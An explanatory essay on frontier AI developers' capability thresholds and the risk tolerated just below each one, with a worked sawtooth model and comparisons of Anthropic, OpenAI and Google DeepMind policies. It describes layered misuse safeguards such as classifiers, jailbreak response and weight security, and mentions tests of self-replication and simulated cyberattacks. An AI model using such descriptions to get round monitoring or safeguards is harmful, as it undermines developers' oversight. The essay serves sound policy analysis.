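# The Risk Tolerated Just Below Each AI Capability Threshold

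## How AI safeguards are tied to capability thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will manage the risk of catastrophe. Their main worries are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or that it could speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. In most of these policies, the company names a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A series of thresholds, each tied to stricter safeguards, forms a safeguard ladder. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

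A model just below a capability threshold requires no new safeguards, even though it may be more dangerous than any model before it. The gap risk is the risk such a model poses with only the existing safeguards in place.

### The if-then rule

Under these commitments, if testing shows that a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before deploying it or, at higher levels, before developing it further. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of biological knowledge that could help someone make weapons. A model with that knowledge would need new protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model.

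Tying safeguards to capability thresholds lets a company plan for a danger that does not exist yet. A company drafting a policy in 2023 could not know which future model would be able to help with a weapon, but it could write down what it would do when one appeared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, argues in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a concrete threshold also keeps developers from paying for safeguards too early or installing them too late.

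According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer first assesses a model's inherent risk, meaning whether it could enable extreme harm if released without additional safeguards. If it could, the developer adds safeguards and assesses whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with them in place, is low enough to go ahead. In the simplest form of this design, the developer never assesses residual risk for a model that stays below the threshold.

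Some safeguards have to be ready well before release. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) distinguished the risks of people using a model from the risks of merely possessing one. A thief can misuse a stolen model even if its developer never meant to release it, so security has to be in place during training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released,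 might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind has a similar scheme. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), are the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that would be significant but less than severe.

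A company may also find that a model has crossed a threshold before the safeguards are ready. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release in that case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delay its most capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

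### From biosafety levels to the Seoul commitments

In September 2023, Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous biological materials. An ASL is a numbered set of safeguards, but people also informally call a model "an ASL-3 model" if it needs the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the group now called METR.

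Anthropic pointed out a limit to the analogy between biosafety levels and ASLs. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, so a regulator can study the hazard before writing the rules, but the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the levels it could foresee and left the others for later.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since, by METR's count. The signatories agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and most of those that later published a policy chose capability. Lawmakers then built on the practice. California's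 Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### Why developers measure capability

A threshold can be set on capability, computing power or risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability with the other two.

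A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can measure compute exactly and forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger because it affects risk only through the abilities that training produces. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

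A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing a given amount by more than a set number of percentage points. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use numerical limits like this. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best kind for AI in principle but the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

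A capability threshold falls between a compute threshold and a risk threshold. Developers can measure capability by giving a model a set of laboratory problems, or by comparing how people perform a task with and without the model's help. The results are more closely tied to harm than a count of training operations is, but they leave out much of what determines risk. Two models with the same knowledge of pathogens pose different risks if one is available to far more people who would use it to kill, or is released after society has become better at stopping outbreaks. Developers use capability as a proxy for risk because they can test for it, but how well it tracks risk depends on their assumptions about these other factors.

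Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and set the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would exceed that limit. When they wrote, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept. Companies were mapping the ways a model could lead to harm, but they mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely one was. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make thresholds too strict. They also warn that thresholds set without a common measure of risk may correspond to different levels of risk in different domains, so a model just below the cybersecurity threshold could be much more dangerous than one just below the biology threshold, or the reverse. The threshold alone therefore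 doesn't show how much risk remains below it.

### One ladder, rung by rung

Anthropic's levels for biological weapons show which safeguards a developer adds at each step. The lowest level, ASL-1, covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model, and requires no safeguards.

ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous ability. The example Anthropic gave in 2023 was a model that can supply information about biological weapons that a search engine would not turn up, but too unreliably to be of practical use. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in this class. The safeguards were already fairly common in the industry:

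- Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and its usage policy forbids them.
- Automated classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful text, check what users ask and what the model answers.
- Users can report dangerous outputs, and the company publishes a document describing the model's abilities and limits.
- Security is strong enough to stop opportunistic thieves.

Anthropic also undertook to keep testing ASL-2 models for signs that they were nearing the next level.

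The wording of the ASL-3 threshold has changed over the years. The current version is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The test is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, so dangerous knowledge alone does not meet the threshold. The result depends on which resources the model is compared with. In 2023, Anthropic used search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which also concerns novices, uses the tools available in 2021.

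At ASL-3 the safeguards become much more extensive. Plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, describe four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls vary the safeguards by user, so a vetted researcher can get help that the general public cannot. Classifiers scan the conversation in real time and can block an answer while the model is still writing it. Slower, more thorough monitoring checks the text afterwards. A response team looks for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and retrains the classifiers to block them. For security, the plans also require more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights, and include planting fake weights to catch intruders.

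The standard of proof also rises. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could not deploy an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had spent many dozens of hours in each subject area trying and failing to get seriously useful help with a catastrophic attack.

Anthropic first released a model under its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

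The next threshold concerns new weapons. Anthropic now says a model reaches it when it could stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. For this level, the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It found fixed lists of controls for future levels too rigid, so it now specifies what a developer should be able to argue about the risk instead.

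The gap between "too unreliable to be useful" and "significantly help" is wide. A model might reliably explain several steps of a procedure and correct a beginner's mistakes, but leave the beginner stuck on the hardest part. Under the if-then rule, such a model stays on ASL-2 safeguards until its developer judges that the help has become significant or can no longer rule that out.

### What "unmitigated" leaves in place

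Policies often define a threshold by what a model could do without safeguards. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for instance, are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". In practice, "without safeguards" means without the new safeguards that the threshold would trigger. Refusal training, usage rules and basic security usually apply below the threshold too, at every level above the most trivial. In 2025, Anthropic described ASL-2 as the baseline under which it had deployed all its models up to that point. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some mitigations as part of its standard development process, before a model reaches any CCL.

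Developers have a reason to disregard a model's refusals when they test for a capability threshold, because further training can remove them. Anthropic judged in 2023 that this would almost certainly cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and someone who stole the weights could do it. The test for ASL-3 therefore assessed the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, so a model that refused every dangerous question could still reach the threshold.

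The ASL-2 baseline reduces the risk from a model below the capability threshold. A casual user who asks for help with a pathogen, for example, will probably get a refusal. But Anthropic designed the baseline for models that it thought could not yet contribute much to a catastrophe. ASL-2 security is meant to stop opportunistic theft, whereas Anthropic describes ASL-3 security as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. A model near the top of the ASL-2 range has the same minimum protection as one near the bottom, but an attacker would gain more by getting past that protection.

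Koessler and colleagues describe a capability threshold as a rule for accepting risk. The developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safeguards are in place. Above the threshold, someone has to argue that the safeguards are adequate. Below it, the risk a developer accepts by releasing a model depends on where it set the threshold and how well its tests can tell which side the model is on. Risk can follow a sawtooth pattern, rising as models approach a threshold, peaking just before the next safeguards arrive, and falling once they do.

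## Why risk climbs between thresholds: a worked model

A short calculation reproduces the sawtooth. Let c be an AI model's capability and r(c) its inherent risk, measured as its yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Let f be the fraction of that risk left after the developer adds safeguards beyond the baseline. The residual risk is f × r(c).

Between two thresholds, f stays constant, so residual risk grows in proportion to r(c). At each threshold, f drops and residual risk drops with it.

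Anthropic's definition of a capability threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has the same elements. A model reaches a threshold when risk would rise meaningfully if it stayed "under the existing set of safeguards", meaning that r(c) has grown too large for the current f. The definition doesn't specify how large is too large, and the paper found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI research, had a fairly precise quantitative definition. Nobody can calculate r(c) from a policy like this, so the numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

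### Two years on the same safeguards

Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000, and doubles every six months, and that thresholds are two years apart. Four doublings multiply the risk by 16, so it reaches 0.16% just below the first threshold. The average over the two years is much lower, about 0.054% a year, because risk stays low for most of the period. More than half of the total risk falls in the last six months.

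At the threshold, the developer adds safeguards that remove 90% of the risk. Two years later, at the next threshold, it adds more safeguards that remove 90% of the remaining risk.

| Point in time | Inherent risk per year | Fraction remaining (f) | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% |
| Just before the first threshold | 0.16% | 1 | 0.16% |
| Just after it | 0.16% | 0.1 | 0.016% |
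| Just before the second threshold | 2.56% | 0.1 | 0.256% |
| Just after it | 2.56% | 0.01 | 0.026% |
| Just before the third threshold | 41% | 0.01 | 0.41% |

The second peak is higher than the first, even though the safeguards worked as well as the developer hoped. Risk grows 16-fold between thresholds and each new set of safeguards cuts it only tenfold, so each peak is 1.6 times the one before. The peaks stop rising only if each set of safeguards cuts risk at least 16-fold, which means removing at least 93.75% of it. Raising the cut from 90% to 94% would be enough to make the peaks slowly shrink.

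The later rows of the table are less believable than the early ones. Inherent risk would pass 100% in the seventh year, so the doubling has to slow down eventually. The second set of safeguards also has to stop 90% of what got past the first, which will be hard if both share a weakness, such as a jailbreak that works on every classifier.

Real thresholds may be further apart in risk than these. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) tentatively suggested setting the ASL-3 threshold at one hundredth of the risk of the ASL-4 threshold, both measured before mitigation. The ASL-3 safeguards would then have to remove 99% of the risk to keep the second peak level with the first. If they removed 90%, the second peak would be ten times as high as the first.

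Developers define thresholds by capability, so the height of a peak depends on how much risk grows from one threshold to the next, not on the two years the model assumes between them. If risk doubled every three months, it would reach the same 0.16% in one year, and people would bear half as much total risk on the way up. But the next climb would begin a year sooner, and the developer would have half as long to prepare its safeguards.

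A six-month doubling is within the range testers have estimated for one capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But task length is not a measure of risk, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long might be much more than twice as dangerous or hardly more dangerous at all.

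### The highest peak is the implied tolerance

A developer that allows itself to release any model below a threshold accepts the risk from the most dangerous model that could fall below it. The developer in the example may never have written down how much risk it will tolerate, but its rules permit 0.16% a year before the first threshold and 0.256% before the second. The highest peak is therefore the risk tolerance that its safeguard ladder implies. If the developer had announced a limit of 0.05%, its models would exceed that limit after about 14 months, ten months before the rules required new safeguards.

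The average is useful for adding up the harm. Over the first two years, it implies a total chance of catastrophe of roughly 0.11%. But developers release models one at a time, and the rule gives the same answer for a model at 0.01% as for one at 0.159%.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "inability arguments" for arguments that a model is safe because it can't do enough harm. Such an argument is sufficient only while the model is below a capability threshold. In the example, the developer relies on an inability argument for two years, and the last model it covers is 16 times as dangerous as the first.

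The implied tolerance describes how much risk a developer's rules permit. The developer can always add safeguards before the rules require them, and if it regularly does, it will run less risk than the rules allow.

### What smaller steps would change

Suppose the developer splits the same 90% cut into four equal proportional steps, one per doubling. Each step leaves about 56% of the risk, because 0.56⁴ is about 0.1. Risk doubles to 0.02% in the first six months, falls to 0.011%, doubles again, and so on. Over the two years, risk now peaks at about 0.028%, compared with 0.16% under a single step.

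The same arithmetic works for other numbers of steps, if they are equally spaced and the last one comes at the end of the second year:

| Steps in two years | Highest annual risk | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160% | 0.054% |
| 2 | 0.051% | 0.025% |
| 4 | 0.028% | 0.017% |
| 8 | 0.021% | 0.015% |
| Continuous tightening | 0.016% | 0.013% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first split. Going from one step to two removes about two thirds of the peak, while going from four to eight removes a quarter of what is left.

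All of these schedules end with the same safeguards and the same risk of 0.016%. Smaller steps help only because some of the safeguards arrive earlier. A developer that installed every safeguard on the first day would lower the risk further, since it would start at 0.001% and never exceed 0.016%. But the developer would also spend two years paying for protection against a danger that was small for most of that time, which thresholds are supposed to avoid.

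### If an attack needs ten steps

Steady doubling is a convenient assumption, but it is probably wrong for some kinds of harm. Many attacks require every step in a chain to work. If an attack needs ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
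| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.7 to 0.8 adds about 8 percentage points to overall success, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds another 24.

The gap risk depends heavily on where on this curve a developer puts its threshold. If the threshold is at 0.5 per step, near the start of the rise, a model just below it completes about one attempt in a thousand, and little gap risk remains. If the threshold is at 0.9, a model just below it completes about one attempt in three. A developer that tested each step separately would see scores of 50% and 90%, and could miss the roughly 350-fold difference in how often the models complete the whole task.

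*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to calculate how long a task a model can finish. A model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 7 in a row. At 99% accuracy this rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Progress that looks slow on single-step tests can therefore be rapid on long tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that error per step typically falls as a power law in computing power. Because computing power has grown exponentially, the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially too.

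For an attack of fixed length, however, this gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose the error rate per step halves repeatedly, from 60% to 30%, 15% and then 7.5%. The chance of success on the ten-step attack rises from 0.01% to 2.8%, 20% and then 46%. The first halving multiplies the chance of success by about 270, and the last by only 2.3. A model in which risk doubles at a steady rate misses both the sharp early rise and the levelling out.

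The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same at every step and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and then test them. In their experiment, a model repeatedly looked up a word's value in a list and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best performer in one set of tests, Qwen3-32B, was finishing without error less than half the time. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

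If an attacker can tell that a step has failed and retry it once, success per step rises from 0.7 to 0.91, and overall success from 2.8% to 39%. Such a retry would be realistic for computer code, which an attacker can easily run again, but less so for a laboratory procedure where a failed step uses up weeks of work or scarce materials.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, show a rise of this kind in practice. AISI has built a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A threshold based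 on the average number of steps would have shown a moderate improvement, but for someone who needs the whole attack to work, the success rate in this test rose from zero to 3 in 10. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

### Releases that jump over the line

The example also treats capability as a smooth curve, but developers release models one at a time, so a new model may land just below a threshold or go straight past it.

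AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers left no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested all three with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. If a developer had set its threshold at solving Zero Energy, none of the three would have fallen just short of it.

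A jump like this can reduce gap risk. If models in the worked example improved fourfold between releases, the last one below the first threshold might have a risk of only 0.04%, well under the 0.16% that the rules permit. The danger then comes from the next model, which has a risk of 0.16% or above and needs the new safeguards from its first day. A larger jump could take it past two thresholds at once. If the developer tests the model and delays release until the safeguards are ready, users never face the extra risk, though thieves might still steal the model first. If the developer misjudges the test and releases a model at 0.64% with the old safeguards, people face four times the supposed peak risk.

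A model's abilities can also grow after the developer has tested it. In AISI's research on simulated attacks, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version, although ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well. A model that scores just below a threshold when tested with a low token limit may be above it for a user who allows more tokens. Buffer zones are partly a response to this.

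### More users, same threshold

The worked example has so far held the number of users fixed. If the number of people who would misuse a model instead doubles every year, and risk grows in proportion, the first peak is 0.64% rather than 0.16%. A capability test would not show this difference.

Dutch flood planners had a similar problem. After the flood of 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high to build the country's dikes. In his solution, each time engineers raised a dike, they returned the probability of flooding to the same value. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2007) argues that when the economy is growing, planners should instead control the expected yearly loss, because more people and property then lie behind the dike. In simple cases, this loss is the probability of a flood times the damage it would do. To keep it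 within constant bounds, the probability of flooding has to fall almost as fast as the potential damage rises.

A fixed capability threshold has the same weakness as van Dantzig's fixed probability. A developer with a growing user base would have to lower its thresholds or strengthen the safeguards at each one to hold peak risk steady. The parallel isn't exact, because risk could grow more slowly than the number of users. New users of a popular product are overwhelmingly ordinary people, and anyone determined to misuse it may have been among the first to sign up.

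Better defences, by contrast, lower r(c) at every level of c. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that developers will keep revising their thresholds because society adapts to what AI can do.

### The cost of many small steps

The dike calculations are also the closest published counterpart to a safeguard ladder, and they support raising protection in steps. Raising a dike has fixed costs, such as drawing up plans and bringing equipment to the site, however small the increase. Eijgenraam therefore concludes that continuous small improvements would waste money. The best policy is to let expected loss rise to a ceiling, raise the dike enough to bring the loss down to a floor, and repeat. TU Delft's textbook *Optimization Example* calls this pattern a "saw-tooth" curve. *Optimal strategies for flood prevention* likewise finds that the best investment schedule is periodic,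 and derives a protection standard from it.

So a sawtooth isn't by itself a sign of carelessness, because some AI safeguards take a lot of work to upgrade, however small the improvement. A developer can't rebuild its computer security every few months, and outside experts need time to test even a modest change to its protections. Other safeguards are easier to tighten gradually. For example, a developer can make a classifier stricter, have people review more flagged conversations, or ask more users to verify their identity.

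The main difference between dikes and AI is how people set the ceiling on risk. In Eijgenraam's model, planners set it by weighing the cost of the next dike improvement against the losses it would prevent. As a rule of thumb, the average expected loss should be close to the yearly cost of a standard improvement. AI developers usually choose a level of capability, and that choice determines the ceiling on risk. Dike planners also have far better data, including water-level records and the value of the property at stake.

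Even so, they sometimes exceed the ceiling. In 2001, new findings showed that the chance of flooding in the Betuwe, an area along the Rhine, was twice the legal limit of 1 in 1,250 per year. The government planned to bring it back under the limit by 2015. Eijgenraam calculated that this was close to the ideal date for the Betuwe, but most other areas were already behind schedule.

### Smooth and bumpy rules

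*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) calls a law "smooth" if gradual changes in the circumstances lead to gradual changes in the legal result, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes has none. In some places, for example, an injured person who was even slightly at fault used to lose all compensation. Most American jurisdictions have since adopted smoother rules that reduce compensation in proportion to the person's share of the blame. An if-then policy is about as bumpy as the old negligence rule, because a small increase in capability can change the required safeguards dramatically at a threshold but doesn't change them between thresholds.

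Kolber's main objection to bumpy rules is that small mistakes can have large effects. A slightly wrong smooth rule gives a slightly wrong result, but if a legislature or a jury puts a sharp line slightly in the wrong place, someone may spend decades longer in prison than they should. For an AI developer, a small error in measuring capability can decide whether a model gets the full set of new safeguards or none of them.

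Making the threshold more precise wouldn't remove the bump. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber 2016) separates the question of whether laws should be smooth or bumpy from the older question of whether to use exact rules or flexible standards. A developer could replace a vague standard like "significantly help" with an exact test score, and the safeguards would still take effect all at once.

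Sharp thresholds also affect behaviour. The forum post *brackets are a bad way to regulate* gives the example of American cocaine sentencing, where the mandatory minimum is five years for any amount from 500 grams to just under 5 kilograms. A trafficker with 500 grams can add more than 4 kilograms without facing a higher minimum. Similarly, a developer can keep improving a model up to the threshold without any new obligations, then faces substantial obligations all at once. The developer therefore has a reason to judge that a borderline model falls just below the threshold.

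Fox and Goldin (2020) argue in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that lawmakers could often replace sharp lines with sliding scales, and that these would often serve the goals of tax policy better. But tax authorities can measure income, and a sliding scale for AI safeguards would need a similarly reliable measure of capability. Sharp lines can also be much easier to apply. American police can arrest a suspect without a warrant more readily for a felony than for a lesser offence. That line fits the seriousness of crimes poorly, but Kolber doubts that there is a better one for officers who have to decide on the spot.

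Sharp thresholds make the most sense where the danger changes sharply. Several people who replied to the post on brackets made this point, noting that a larger quantity of drugs may indicate a dealer and not just a heavier user. The ten-step attack is similar. If the chance of success rises steeply over a narrow range of ability, a single threshold set where the rise begins will cover most of the danger. A sharp threshold leaves more of the risk uncovered when risk grows steadily.

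Judges can also soften the effect of legal thresholds. Kolber points out that a judge who can choose from a range of sentences may give someone barely guilty of murder a term close to the maximum for manslaughter. Similarly, a developer could keep its thresholds and still tighten access and monitoring for models that come close to one.

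## What developers' policies accept below each threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe in their policies what a model just below a threshold can do, and what happens once tests show that it has not reached the threshold. They give no figure for the risk they accept from such a model, but a reader can work out from these descriptions roughly how much danger each company will accept before it requires new safeguards.

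### What a model can do and still fall short

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic defined ASL-2 models as ones that "do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe" but show early signs of the abilities that would. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. The policy's wording was looser elsewhere. Its summary table described ASL-2 models as having no capabilities "likely to cause catastrophe", and Anthropic classed Claude 2 as ASL-2 because it did not appear to present "significant actual risks".

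The three standards differ considerably in how much risk they allow. A model with a 0.16% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the first peak in the worked example, fails the strictest standard because it poses a risk. It easily meets the standard of being unlikely to cause a catastrophe. People could disagree about whether it meets the remaining standard, which depends on whether 0.16% is significant.

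A model reached ASL-3 for misuse if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. A model that increased the risk only a little fitted neither the ASL-2 nor the ASL-3 definition. In practice it would have stayed on ASL-2 safeguards, because the policy didn't require more.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation. A medium model could meaningfully improve existing experts' ability to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, for example by supplying practical know-how or information about specific suppliers. OpenAI considered the risk limited because these experts already had significant expertise and a reputation.

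OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes similar models. It has three tiers. Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats has the same wording as the High threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, and Tier 2 for cyberattacks is very close to it, so Tier 1 describes models below High.

| Area | Deployable in 2023 (medium) | Below High in 2026 (Tier 1) | High (Tier 2) |
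|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meaningfully helps experts create a known threat | Gives experts minor uplift or lowers barriers for them | Meaningfully helps novices create a known threat |
| Cyberattacks | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by more than a factor of two | May give material technical help to active operations that use known methods | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities |

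OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 are more worrying than "minor uplift" suggests. For biological and chemical weapons, they include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. For cyberattacks, they include help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that lets a campaign last longer.

A beginner could learn a lot from step-by-step guidance that might teach an expert little. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 also include troubleshooting, but accurate enough for a non-specialist to succeed. The boundary between the tiers therefore depends on what a beginner could achieve with the model's help, which is hard to judge from the model's answers alone.

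A model can do everything in the Tier 1 column before OpenAI's requirements for High capability apply. However, OpenAI doesn't treat a Tier 1 rating as proof that a model is safe enough. It also weighs the probability and scale of harm and the safeguards in place, and it adds a safety margin.

### What happens after a model falls short

Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model reaches neither a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) nor a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It says such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to scenarios of significant or severe harm.

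Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level (CCL) at the minimum capabilities a model would need for that harm to be possible. If the company has found all the important routes to harm and its tests are accurate, a model below every CCL lacks capabilities essential to those routes.

The argument is weaker if an attacker can get what the model doesn't provide elsewhere, perhaps from a second model or a colleague with laboratory experience. Small contributions to risk can also add up when millions of people use a model, or when a model is just below several thresholds at once. Google DeepMind requires a residual risk assessment only for models that reach a TCL or CCL, so nobody has to estimate the combined risk for a model below those levels.

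OpenAI similarly runs a set of automated tests on a model before deployment, with warning scores chosen in advance. If the model stays below those scores, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High capability and "recommend no further action". Smaller or specialised models that OpenAI derives from a model below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures either, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, but it doesn't have to apply them until it formally decides that the model has crossed.

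In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic explained that models stored under ASL-2 safeguards had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds.

### How the thresholds have moved

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it kept only the High and Critical thresholds. It removed "low" and "medium" because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. The 2023 framework banned deploying any model rated above medium, which is the same as banning any model rated high or critical, so OpenAI could drop the lower grades without changing which models needed safeguards.

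The change made the accepted level of risk harder to see. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could deploy a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced its risk to medium, a level with a public definition. The same ceiling applied to models that had never needed safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it no longer names a level to compare the result with.

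A critic made a related point in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The critic accepted that people had agreed to the release of medium-risk models and that any decent model would be at least medium by then, but argued that the lower grades had given people a scale for comparing models and let them ask how dangerous a medium model was. OpenAI itself argued in 2023 that monitoring gradations of risk would help it get ahead of escalating threats.

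OpenAI also changed what counts as High. In 2023, a model reached High if it could enable an expert to develop a new type of biological or chemical threat. OpenAI reasoned that even a weak new threat would be an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines might be weak or non-existent. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it can help novices create known threats, and Critical if it can enable experts to develop highly dangerous new ones. Helping an expert develop a less dangerous new threat is no longer enough to reach either threshold.

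OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. The cybersecurity threshold may have become stricter, because the 2023 version required high-value exploits against hardened targets, while the 2025 version also counts automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" ones.

Anthropic relaxed one of its thresholds too. In 2023, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it concluded that abilities at this level did not require ASL-3 safeguards. The change widened the range of models that could stay on ASL-2 safeguards. If Anthropic was right, the original threshold was too strict, which is the mistake Koessler and colleagues warned about.

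### Google DeepMind's lower step

Google DeepMind added TCLs in April 2026. A model that reaches a TCL is no longer accepted automatically, whereas alert thresholds only warn that a model may be approaching a CCL. Before releasing a model that has reached a TCL to the public, Google DeepMind has to judge that safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level and that the security of the model's weights is adequate.

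The requirements at a TCL are lighter than at a CCL and don't include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind prepares one for a model that reaches a CCL.

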